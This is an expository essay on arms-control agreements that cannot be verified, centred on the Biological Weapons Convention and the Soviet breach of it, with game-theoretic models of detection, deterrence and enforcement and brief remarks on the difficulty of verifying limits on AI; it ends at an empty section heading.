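# Agreements that cannot be verified, and what happens when cheating is discovered

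## Unverified and unverifiable agreements, and the ban on biological weapons

Some international agreements limit conduct that the parties cannot reliably check. The main historical case is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in which states promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins as weapons. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. It has no inspectors and no procedure for establishing whether a member is complying. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union became its depositaries, which hold the ratification documents and notify the other members. Despite this role, the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme in breach of the treaty. Russia admitted this in 1992. According to Leitenberg (1996), in *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, this was the only time a superpower had admitted to total violation of an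 arms control treaty made since the Second World War. The ban remains in force, and Kiribati became the treaty's 189th member in May 2025 (Lele, 2025, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*).

Why did states sign a ban on biological weapons that they could not verify, and what did they gain from it? The same questions apply to proposed limits on artificial intelligence, some of which would also be hard to verify.

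### Verification and its absence

Verification means agreed procedures, such as inspections or data exchanges, for judging whether a party keeps an agreement. Monitoring means gathering the observations used to make that judgement, and compliance means meeting the agreement's obligations. Where a treaty provides no verification, governments still have their national means, the satellites, spies, intercepted messages and defectors through which they can learn about another state without its cooperation.

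Access sufficient to prove compliance with an agreement may also reveal secrets that an adversary can exploit. This problem is called the transparency–security trade-off. *The politics of verification*, a mid-1980s chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses the example of President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, which would have let the United States and the Soviet Union freely survey each other's territory from the air. The plan could have eased fears of surprise attack, but it would also have given American bomber planners the target data they lacked for a strike on Soviet nuclear forces. Moscow refused it mainly for that reason.

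An unverified agreement contains no verification procedures, whether or not they would be possible. One example is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It provides for no checks, but a gas attack leaves victims and residues that outsiders can examine. In 1988 the UN Security Council and General Assembly endorsed a mechanism for investigating alleged use (The Trench, *Meaning of Emergency Assistance*, 2018). An unverifiable agreement is one that nobody could check with the means available, even if the parties wanted to. A pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is unverifiable because no inspector can find out today what a government would do in a crisis ten years from now.

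The BWC is unverified, but whether it is also unverifiable depends on how much certainty one requires. Fred Mulley, the British minister who presented the first draft, told the House of Commons in July 1969 that no advance inspection could guarantee the absence of illicit manufacture (Hansard, 1969). In 1991 the members set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a technical standpoint. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) says that the group evaluated 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that combinations of them would strengthen the treaty, though some of the technologies had shortcomings. The members then opened talks on a binding protocol, under a mandate which recognised that "effective verification could reinforce the Convention" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025), a much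 lower standard than a guarantee that nobody is breaking it.

Those talks failed in 2001, when the United States rejected a compromise text as ineffective because inspectors would find too little. Revill and colleagues add that Washington worried inspectors would see its biodefence secrets, and that American drug and biotechnology companies feared the theft of commercial secrets.

Politicians can also call an agreement "unverifiable" for political reasons. The Reagan administration said this of a proposed ban on anti-satellite weapons, but the SIPRI chapter cites analysts who made a strong case that such a ban would be highly verifiable. It also cites a study which concluded that many of the officials concerned opposed any such ban, with or without verification.

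Cheating tends to come to light in stages: suspicion, detection, proof that convinces others, and sometimes admission. A government suspects cheating when its evidence fits both cheating and innocent explanations. In 1963, nine years before the treaty, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was actively researching biological warfare but had too little evidence for a firm judgement about offensive work. An outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 strengthened the suspicion but did not resolve it. Detection comes when a government is itself confident that another party is cheating. For Britain and the United States, the decisive event was the arrival in Britain in 1989 of a senior defector, Vladimir Pasechnik. A confident government may still fail to convince others, because it may be unwilling to publish what a defector has told it and other states may distrust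 the accuser.

Moscow's admission came last, and slowly. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, denied the programme when the American president and the British prime minister pressed him. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, conceded "a lag in implementing" the treaty. Even then, Russia admitted less than it was accused of. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, whom Yeltsin had chosen to head the committee on ending the programme, told a Russian newspaper that there had been no stockpiles. Four months later, Leitenberg recounts, the US government formally found that the programme had included "production, weaponization, and stockpiling".

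### What the treaty prohibits

The Geneva Protocol had banned the use of biological weapons but not their development or possession, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. The BWC's text, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological...*, goes further. It begins with a promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. The same promise covers bombs, sprayers and any other hardware that a state has designed for attacking people with them.

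Whether the agents themselves are lawful depends on their purpose. Article I names no forbidden organism and sets no maximum quantity. A vaccine laboratory can lawfully grow anthrax bacteria while a weapons plant cannot, even though both may use the same kind of fermenter. Arms controllers use the term "dual use" for equipment or activities that have both peaceful and military uses. A filled bomb is easier to recognise, but a state can do years of forbidden work before it has one.

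The BWC does not list research among the acts it forbids, and states have a defensive reason to do a lot of it. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the National Security Council order that ended the American weapons programme, limited the United States to defensive work but expressly allowed research into the offensive aspects that defence required. In 1986 the Soviet ambassador falsely assured a conference of BWC members that his country did no research or development "for the purposes of producing or perfecting that kind of weapon". To show from a visit that this was false, an inspector would have had to establish the purpose of a laboratory's work, which is harder than establishing what the work was.

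The provisions for dealing with doubts are brief. Under Article V, members agree to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems. Under Article VI, a member that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council, enclosing "all possible evidence", and every member promises to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The complainant therefore needs evidence before anyone investigates. The Soviet Union, like the other two depositaries, had a permanent seat on the Council and so had a veto. The Trench reports that members have since worked out a consultative mechanism under Article V, but in 2022 Revill and colleagues were still calling for fuller procedures under both articles.

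Article XII required only one conference, five years after entry into force, to review how the treaty was working. But members have held nine since 1980, and the tenth is due in 2027, according to a United Nations leaflet, *Biological Weapons Convention* (2022). At the second, in 1986, members agreed to exchange information each year as a confidence-building measure, but nobody checks the information they submit.

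Article XIII also lets a member withdraw lawfully on three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The Soviet government never used this option, preferring to stay in the treaty and cheat.

### Why there were no inspections

The United States renounced biological weapons before the treaty and not as part of any bargain. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, summarised a review of these weapons. According to the summary, biological agents were cheap and potent, but hard to control and unreliable in their effects. They acted too slowly for timely retaliation and would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They also decayed, so the stockpile needed constant replacement (16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year). The staff concluded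 that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". The four policy options ranged from a full arsenal to research for defence only, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured research for defence only.

The same paper conceded that intelligence on other countries' programmes was very limited, that virtually any industrial nation could make the agents, and that the threat was "unclear, undefined and undetectable". The staff did not see this as a reason to keep an American arsenal, because they thought it would neither deter a hidden attack nor answer one in time. The National Security Council's *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* added that a purely defensive programme was the only choice that left Washington free to support the British draft treaty. They also noted that the country could quickly make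 agents again if it kept a research base and the existing factory in readiness, but it later destroyed the factory.

Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, announced the decision on 25 November. The United States would give up all forms of biological warfare, limit itself to defensive research and support the principles of the British draft. His formal order of the same day also told the Director of Central Intelligence to keep watching other states' capabilities, so national means of monitoring were part of the policy from the start.

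The Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons. The United States replied that chemical weapons were different because armies had used them in modern war and many states kept them as a deterrent. These states would not disarm without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. Governments thus demanded more verification for weapons they valued more, and could do without it for biological weapons because they saw little value in them. On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union gave way and submitted a draft treaty on biological weapons alone. In *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, Guhin told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, the same day that the draft looked very similar to the British text.

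Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, sent to Nixon that spring, explains most plainly why nobody insisted on inspection. Effective on-site verification would have to be "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and the weapons were of questionable use, so all agencies considered a complaint procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". The treaty would also bind other countries to a policy that the United States had already adopted alone.

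The last point is sound. A state that has already given up a weapon loses little by signing a ban on it, whether or not compliance is checked, and the ban may restrain another state. The inference introduced by "hence" is weaker. The only available system is adequate only if cheating would hardly matter or hardly tempt anyone, and the American agencies assumed that the Soviet Union would be no more tempted than the United States. Leitenberg finds that most of the Soviet institutes that violated the treaty were established after 1972–75, by which time the United States had already dismantled most of its programme.

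Soviet secrecy seems to be only part of the reason the ban lacked verification. Leitenberg says that Moscow would not consider on-site verification before 1986, but the SIPRI chapter gives a more mixed picture. In a survey of past verification proposals, 20 of 22 American ones included intrusive measures, as did 6 of 9 Soviet ones. These counts are weak evidence of sincerity, because some of the Soviet offers belonged to schemes for general disarmament that had no chance of being adopted, and some of the American ones were made to be refused. The two sides also differed in doctrine. Soviet negotiators wanted to agree on disarmament first and discuss controls afterwards; one of them compared the American approach to quarrelling over mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Moscow would very probably have refused inspection of its biological laboratories in 1971, but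 Kissinger's memorandum shows that Washington had no great wish to ask for it.

When the UN General Assembly commended the treaty by 110 votes to none, France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate. China, which had taken no part in the talks, called the treaty a "sham" because it left out chemical weapons.

### Timeline, 1969 to 1996

Most of the dates up to 1975, and those of the later conferences, come from the U.S. Department of State history. Most of the dates for the Soviet programme come from Leitenberg.

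| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 1969 | Britain tables a draft ban on biological weapons alone |
| 25 November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons |
| 14 February 1970 | The United States extends its renunciation to toxins |
| 30 March 1971 | The Soviet Union accepts a separate biological treaty |
| 5 August 1971 | Washington and Moscow submit identical drafts |
| 10 April 1972 | The BWC opens for signature |
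| 26 March 1975 | The BWC enters into force |
| 1979 | Anthrax breaks out in Sverdlovsk |
| 1980 | First review conference |
| 1984 | US annual reports begin to cite Soviet non-compliance |
| September 1986 | Second review conference agrees on yearly data exchanges |
| October 1987 | The Soviet Union makes its first declaration |
| 1989 | Pasechnik defects to Britain |
| 1991 | First foreign visits to a Soviet facility; third review conference creates VEREX |
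| January 1992 | Yeltsin concedes a "lag" in carrying out the treaty |
| April 1992 | Yeltsin decrees an end to activities in breach of the treaty |
| September 1992 | Russia, Britain and the United States agree on mutual visits (the Trilateral process) |
| January 1993 | Washington finds that the Russian programme violated the BWC until at least March 1992 |
| September 1994 | A special conference opens the way to talks on a protocol |
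| May 1996 | Russia's military biological sites remain closed to Western visitors |

### What an agreement might accomplish without verification

An agreement that nobody can check might still change how its parties behave, set a standard, produce information or prepare them to respond to breaches. It can succeed at some of these and fail at others.

Changed conduct is the most important of the four and the hardest to show. It requires comparing what states did with what they would have done without the treaty, and a secret programme that never began leaves no evidence. The United States gave up its biological arsenal before there was a treaty, so the treaty was not the cause. Canada, Sweden and Britain said at about the same time that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any.

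A norm is a shared rule of conduct, visible in what states do, how they justify it and how they react to breaches. The preamble of the BWC calls the use of biological agents as weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". When the Soviet ambassador denied in 1986 that his country had such weapons, he showed some respect for the norm by not claiming a right to them. But a government may also hide a weapon for military reasons, so denial alone is weak evidence that a norm has any force.

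A treaty can produce information even when nobody verifies compliance. The Soviet declaration of 1987 listed five laboratories under the Ministry of Defence. In 1989 a later declaration and Pasechnik's account revealed another system of laboratories under nominally civilian agencies, including Biopreparat. The first declaration was badly incomplete, but it gave other states a written government account to compare with what they learned by national means.

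Preparing a response to cheating means deciding in advance what counts as a breach, where to take a complaint and what to do if the complaint fails. The BWC provides a definition and a forum, though an accused great power can block the forum. Members can also prepare at home, as the United States did when it continued defensive research and intelligence work after 1969. A treaty also sets a standard that outsiders can use to impose their own penalties. When Russia wanted American money to help destroy its strategic weapons, US legislation required the president to certify that Russia was committed to complying with its arms control agreements, including the BWC, before it could receive the aid.

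## What theory predicts about agreements nobody can inspect

Kissinger could recommend a treaty without inspections because he doubted the weapons were useful. Game theorists have since formalized this kind of reasoning. In their models, a ban can hold without inspectors if the weapon is worth little to a cheater, or if a rival would probably notice the cheating and the cheater has a lot to lose.

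Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms. Arming is expensive, and two rivals could in principle divide whatever they are quarrelling over just as they would after an arms race, without spending the money. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in. They therefore need to explain both when a deal can survive without inspectors and why states so often refuse to admit them.

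### A deal without inspectors

The model has two states, B, which might arm, and A, which watches it. They bargain over something divisible, such as territory, worth 1 per period in total. At the start of each period, A either offers B a share or takes a costly step against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If B accepts the offer, it then decides whether to invest secretly in a new weapon. Investing costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes public at once, and B can use its new strength to demand a larger share. If the investment fails, B must invest again for another try. A may learn of the investment before the next offer, with a probability τ that depends on A's national means.

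Coe and Vaynman assume that B benefits from arming if there is no deal. B then arms, A either tolerates this or retaliates, and both states waste resources either way. They can avoid this waste with a deal under which B stays unarmed and A offers it a larger share than it would otherwise get. If A catches B investing in arms, the deal ends and both states act as they would without one. Coe and Vaynman call the deal closed when B allows no monitoring.

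To see when a closed deal holds, suppose B is considering cheating once. Let V be what B can expect from the future after the deal has collapsed, and let S be the surplus, the total the two states save by having the deal. A will not give more for the deal than it is worth, so if B complies, it can expect at most V + S from next period on.

If B cheats, it pays k now. With probability λ the weapon works and B gets W, its payoff once armed. With probability (1−λ)τ the attempt fails and A notices, which leaves B with V. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and B still has V + S. B also cares a little less about next period than about this one, so it multiplies future payoffs by a discount factor δ, a number just below 1. Comparing the two courses and rearranging gives the condition for a closed deal:

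δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W−V]

The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, which is the probability that the deal ends multiplied by the surplus B would lose. The right side is B's expected net gain, which is the chance of success multiplied by the improvement the weapon brings, minus the cost of trying. The numbers in the last column below are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
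|---|---|---|
| δ | Discount factor: how much next period counts compared with this one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that secret arming succeeds in one period | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A notices a failed attempt by national means | to find |
| S | Surplus from the deal | 2 |
| k | Cost of one attempt to arm | 0.05 |
| W−V | The prize: B's payoff once armed, less its payoff after the deal collapses | 3, then 6 |

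With a prize of 3, the right side is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.22, and the left side is 0.18 + 1.62τ. B stays honest if τ is at least about 0.025, a one-in-forty chance of detection in each period. With a prize of 6, the right side rises to 0.49, and τ must be at least about 0.19, or nearly one in five. The necessary detection rate can grow much faster than the prize. Here, doubling the prize makes it almost eight times as high.

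The required τ also depends on the other terms. If the prize is 3 and the surplus is halved to 1, τ must be 0.16. If the surplus stays at 2 but the weapon is easier to make, so that λ is 0.2, τ must be 0.09. And if each attempt costs 0.09 instead of 0.05, the deal holds even when A has no chance of noticing a failed attempt. This last case, in which the weapon is barely worth making and so nobody needs to look for it, is close to Kissinger's argument.

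Coe and Vaynman draw several predictions from the condition. A state that is proficient in nuclear technology needs closer watching than a beginner, because a secret effort would succeed sooner. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance of power less when the other side already expects a hundred. Warships are easier to limit without inspection than cyber weapons, because spies can photograph ships. The great powers limited their large warships between the world wars without inspections.

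The example changes one number at a time, but in the full model the numbers are linked. S is what the two sides would waste on arming or conflict without a deal, and a bigger prize affects how they would behave in that case. The figures therefore illustrate the inequality and do not describe any real rivalry.

Two of the model's assumptions fit biological weapons badly. One is that success becomes public. Coe and Vaynman reason that a newly armed state wants to show its strength so that it can bargain with it. The model's result depends heavily on this assumption. Under the first set of numbers, a state that tried to arm in every period would have only about an 18 per cent chance of being caught before it succeeded, but the deal still holds because success also ends it. The Soviet Union, however, hid its germ weapons after it had made them. If a cheat could enjoy the prize in secret and keep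 the benefits of the deal, the necessary τ would be about 0.14 for a prize of 3 and 0.30 for a prize of 6.

The other doubtful assumption is that both states know all the numbers, including how much the weapon is worth to B. Under that assumption, A never makes a deal that it expects B to break, so the model cannot account for the BWC, which Moscow signed and then broke on a vast scale. The outcome is easier to explain if Washington wrongly assumed that Moscow valued germ weapons as little as Washington did. By the model's logic, the treaty also gave Moscow little incentive to comply. In the model, A keeps B honest by rewarding good behaviour and threatening to stop, but the United States had little to withdraw because it had already renounced its own weapons.

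### Why a state may refuse inspectors

If B opens its territory to monitoring, A becomes more likely to notice cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. With perfect inspection, A would see B's cheating immediately and could respond as well as it could without a treaty. Neither side would lose militarily by signing, and both would save money.

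Real inspectors see more than whether B is complying, which creates the transparency–security trade-off. B must be open enough that it would not gain by cheating, but not so open that A would gain more by attacking, or by arming against the weaknesses its inspectors had found, than by keeping the agreement. If the least openness that would reassure A is more than B can safely allow, no level of inspection is acceptable to both. A could promise not to misuse what it learned, but nothing would make it keep that promise.

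Which activities an agreement limits depends on what else inspectors would see when checking for them. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on assembling bombs from it. The material comes from a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. Assembly is a small job that a state could do quickly at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit those bases and would see much of what else happens there.

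Their most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, whose task was to conceal Iraq's weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office guarded him, so inspections could also reveal information useful to the United States, which was trying to organise his overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspections, and senior American officials took this as proof of guilt.

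Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off between transparency and security, the United States and Iraq would have reached a deal and avoided war in 2003. That is hard to establish, because Washington may have wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that Iraq's leaders considered this trade-off, since officials in captured recordings of Saddam's meetings discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

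Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of cheating. In the proofs in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, B keeps monitors out even when there is no deal and everyone knows it is arming, because openness would weaken it in a conflict.

Careful design can sometimes reduce the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. American negotiators asked for access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. They knew that some violations might go undetected but judged the protection good enough.

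### Technologies that resist inspection

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask which technologies make the trade-off severe. Calling a technology dual use does not help much, because almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so they look instead at two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the size and shape of the equipment, on whether both uses require the same development work, on where states deploy the thing, and on how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. The harder it is to distinguish the uses, the more monitoring an agreement needs. The wider the use, the more secrets the monitors will come across. Combining the two properties gives four predictions:

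| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range rockets since 1970) | Agreements based on national means or restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities (nuclear material) | "Dead zone" with little hope of agreement (cyber weapons, drones since 2006) |

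A technology can move from one category to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same sites. The United States wanted to inspect both before freezing missile numbers, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s military missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known launch centres. Washington dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe say that better satellites had little to do with this, whereas Coe and Vaynman had earlier attributed it to satellites. On either account, the Americans had become better able to check without Soviet help.

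Vaynman and Volpe tested their predictions on 24 military technologies, which they divided into 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time. By their own scoring, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The moderate case is biological technology since 1953, roughly the start of molecular biology. It falls in the theory's "dead zone", where no agreement should emerge, yet the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) exists. They answer that the treaty's verification problems were so serious that it was flawed as a cooperative institution. That describes the BWC fairly, but it means that both a missing agreement and an uninspected one can count as support for the theory.

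Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology the same scores as modern biology: its military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and it is little used by armed forces but widely used in the civilian economy. Yet they place it outside the dead zone, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections. These two properties therefore cannot fully explain why that treaty has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention has none. Another reason may be that governments valued chemical weapons more than biological ones when they separated the two subjects in 1971.

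The theory also relies on official records that may not give a government's full reasons for rejecting an agreement. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons and that inspections would expose sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe treat the report as evidence that technology prevented an agreement, but the SIPRI chapter gives reason to think that officials called the ban unverifiable partly because they did not want it. Inspections thorough enough to verify an agreement often would expose sensitive information, so governments can plausibly use that risk as an excuse.

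Artificial intelligence, in Vaynman and Volpe's view, will probably end up in the dead zone as well.

### False alarms

So far, state A can miss cheating but never mistakes innocent activity for cheating. Coe and Vaynman mention in a note that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, while a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain. With biological weapons, the rate could well be high. A new fermenter, a secretive laboratory or an outbreak of disease may have an innocent explanation, and a government that reacts to each of them will sometimes punish a state that has kept its word.

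In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. No firm can see how much the others produce. The firms see only the market price, which falls if somebody cheats but also if customers happen to buy less. Green and Porter showed that the firms can still cooperate by following a rule. They all keep to the agreed output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it drops below that level, they all produce freely for a fixed time, in effect a price war, and then return to the agreement.

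If the rule is well chosen, no firm ever cheats, but weak demand still sometimes causes price wars. In these wars, firms punish one another even though they all know that nobody cheated. If they excused low prices for that reason, cheating would go unpunished and firms would start to cheat.

False alarms make the closed-deal condition harder to meet. Let f be the chance that A sees cheating in a period when B has complied. B has less reason to comply if it may lose the deal anyway, so the bracket on the left side becomes λ + τ(1−λ) − f. With a prize of 3 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, τ must be 0.08 instead of 0.025. The real requirement is higher still, because false alarms also destroy part of the surplus. If the first alarm ended the deal for good, an agreement between two states that always complied would last 20 periods on average at that rate.

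For this reason it can make sense to limit how long a punishment lasts and then let cooperation resume, though too short a punishment will not deter cheating. A government faces a similar choice about how much evidence to require before it punishes. Acting on thin evidence will catch more cheats but also punish more innocent parties, and waiting for certainty could delay a response for a very long time.

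The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same public price. Intelligence about a foreign laboratory is usually private, so the accused state may not know what its accuser has seen, and other states may doubt whether the accuser has seen anything.

### What a good record of compliance can show

Many international lawyers think these models are wrong to start by treating every state as a potential cheat. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states have a general tendency to keep their treaties. Governments have limited time, and following an existing rule takes less of it than deciding again each week whether to obey. Negotiators shape a treaty to suit the states that will sign it, and negotiating may change how they see their own countries' interests. Once the treaty is in force, officials treat compliance as normal, and anyone who proposes an outright violation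 has to work hard to persuade them.

Chayes and Chayes argue that when states fail to comply, it is often for reasons other than a deliberate decision to cheat. The text may be ambiguous, the government may lack the capacity to carry it out, or social and economic conditions may have changed. In such cases, the useful responses are consultation, technical help and greater openness. They think sanctions are costly and hard to organise, and they doubt that sanctions work. In their view, a treaty does not need perfect compliance, only a level that its members find acceptable given what it is meant to protect.

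Chayes and Chayes call their starting point an assumption, and say that nobody can prove either it or the rival view that states keep their word only when it suits them. To illustrate the problem, they ask how one should weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and enforcement is rare, but deny that this makes enforcement unimportant. They explain why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has done any harm, so she counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts. She finds equally few in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras with fewer rehearsals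 may have chosen easier music.

States choose which treaties to join, and they may avoid promises that would need strong enforcement. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that states promised what they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by what they call its depth of cooperation, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their theoretical example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if they did not cooperate. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a cheat faces two periods of retaliation. With deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the punishment must grow. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

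Some Cold War agreements look shallow by this test. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. The second allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. In trade, however, governments strengthened enforcement as their promises became more demanding. When they agreed on deep cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also gave the new World Trade Organization a much more automatic procedure for authorising retaliation.

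Downs and colleagues admit that some evidence counts against their argument. The treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms around the end of the Cold War required large cuts but had no enforcement provisions. They reply that the old Soviet system had disappeared, so comparing these treaties with its earlier behaviour exaggerates their depth. This reply has some merit, but it also shows how hard depth is to measure. Depth depends on an estimate of what would have happened without a treaty, and a critic can nearly always propose a different estimate.

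The BWC was a shallow agreement for members that had already renounced the weapons or had never wanted them. They gave up little, so their compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's power. It was a deep agreement for the Soviet Union, which would have had to give up a large programme, and there the treaty failed. Downs and colleagues would expect this result from a deep promise without enforcement. The explanations that Chayes and Chayes favour, such as unclear terms and limited administrative capacity, do not fit Moscow's conduct well, because neither would lead a state to build a network of secret laboratories. They may still explain why ordinary members file declarations late or have no law to carry out the ban.

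The two camps also disagree about what openness achieves. The managerial school, as Downs and colleagues call the Chayeses and those who share their outlook, holds that a high risk of discovery can deter a violator even if no sanctions follow. Downs and colleagues rely on an argument from the early 1960s to reply that openness matters almost entirely because of the reaction it provokes.

### After detection

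Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the debate on arms control paid too much attention to catching cheats. In his RAND Corporation study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences of being caught to outweigh the gains from cheating. He repeated the argument the next year in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?"

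Iklé examined the consequences a violator might face. He was sceptical about the anger of world opinion, which he thought impotent partly because "memory is so short" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). The injured country can also impose political and economic sanctions, which Iklé expected to impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also foresaw that the injured country might hesitate because its other long-term policies seemed more important than answering one violation.

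Iklé divided military responses into restorative and punitive measures. Restorative measures bring back the military situation that would have existed without the agreement. If one side has secretly tested a weapon, for instance, the other resumes testing. Iklé thought this prospect would deter very little. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because the worst that could happen to a cheat was to end up where it would have been anyway.

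Suppose that successful cheating is worth G and that the violator is caught with probability p. If restoration returns the violator exactly to where it started, its expected gain is (1−p)G. That is positive even when detection is 90 per cent likely, so only the cost of the cheating itself deters the violator. A penalty L on top of restoration will deter it if pL is greater than (1−p)G. The penalty must therefore exceed G if the chance of detection is one in two, and 4G if it is one in five. Agreements that are hard to verify need the heaviest penalties, even though their violations are the hardest to prove.

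In Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, restoration can deter cheating. If A catches B, the two states merely return to having no deal, and this threat keeps B honest if the condition holds. B would lose a valuable concession that it receives for as long as it complies, whereas Iklé had in mind a violator that valued the treaty no more than having no treaty. The Soviet position under the BWC was closer to Iklé's case, since Moscow received no concession for complying that Washington could have withdrawn.

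Iklé therefore wanted punitive measures that went beyond restoration. The injured country should treat a violation as evidence of aggressive intentions, stop basing its policy on negotiated restraint and build up its forces. The violator would then have to fear a lasting setback. Iklé said that the injured country must show in advance that it is determined to make "a double sacrifice", by paying more for defence and by risking a sharper military competition.

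In Coe and Vaynman's proofs, A cannot credibly threaten anything worse than a return to life without a deal, because carrying out a harsher threat would hurt A as well. Iklé offers a possible reason a government might still follow through, which is that discovering the cheating changes what it believes. A government that has just learned that its rival is dangerous may want more weapons for its own safety, apart from any wish to punish. Coe and Vaynman exclude this effect because in their proofs A knows B's temptations from the start.

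Forty years after Iklé's essay, Roberts asked whether Iklé's pessimism still held. Iklé had been thinking almost entirely about a proposed nuclear test ban, in a world with two superpowers. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures. Several treaties had their own bodies for dealing with suspected violations, governments had learned more about using sanctions, and the UN Security Council had become the last resort for enforcing the main treaties. The worst offenders were now smaller states, against which military action was at least conceivable.

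Other changes made enforcement harder. When two superpowers faced each other, a Soviet violation threatened the United States directly. In a treaty with many members, a particular cheat may threaten only a few. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states had shown little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's. Iklé had said the public must find the evidence authoritative and impartial, but many American allies no longer trusted Washington to get its facts right. Roberts adds that they may have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to act on it.

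Restoration makes even less sense for biological weapons than it did for nuclear tests. Roberts points out that the United States was not going to answer Russian violations by rebuilding the biological arsenal it had abandoned in 1969. It could still take defensive measures, such as protecting its troops, and apply other kinds of pressure, but neither would have restored what the treaty was supposed to provide.

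Roberts concluded that the setting had changed fundamentally but that the problem had hardly changed. He found few cases in which other states had brought a violator back into compliance, except where its regime changed, as in Russia. His main examples also show how hard it is to know whether a violation is still going on. He treated Iraq in 2001 as an established and urgent case of non-compliance. Iraq was certainly defying the inspectors, and it had cheated before, but by Coe and Vaynman's account it had suspended its weapons programmes five years earlier. Iklé's readers could hardly have called the 2003 invasion too weak a punishment, but the weapons it was supposed to remove no longer existed.

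### Rebuilding trust, and keeping evidence secret

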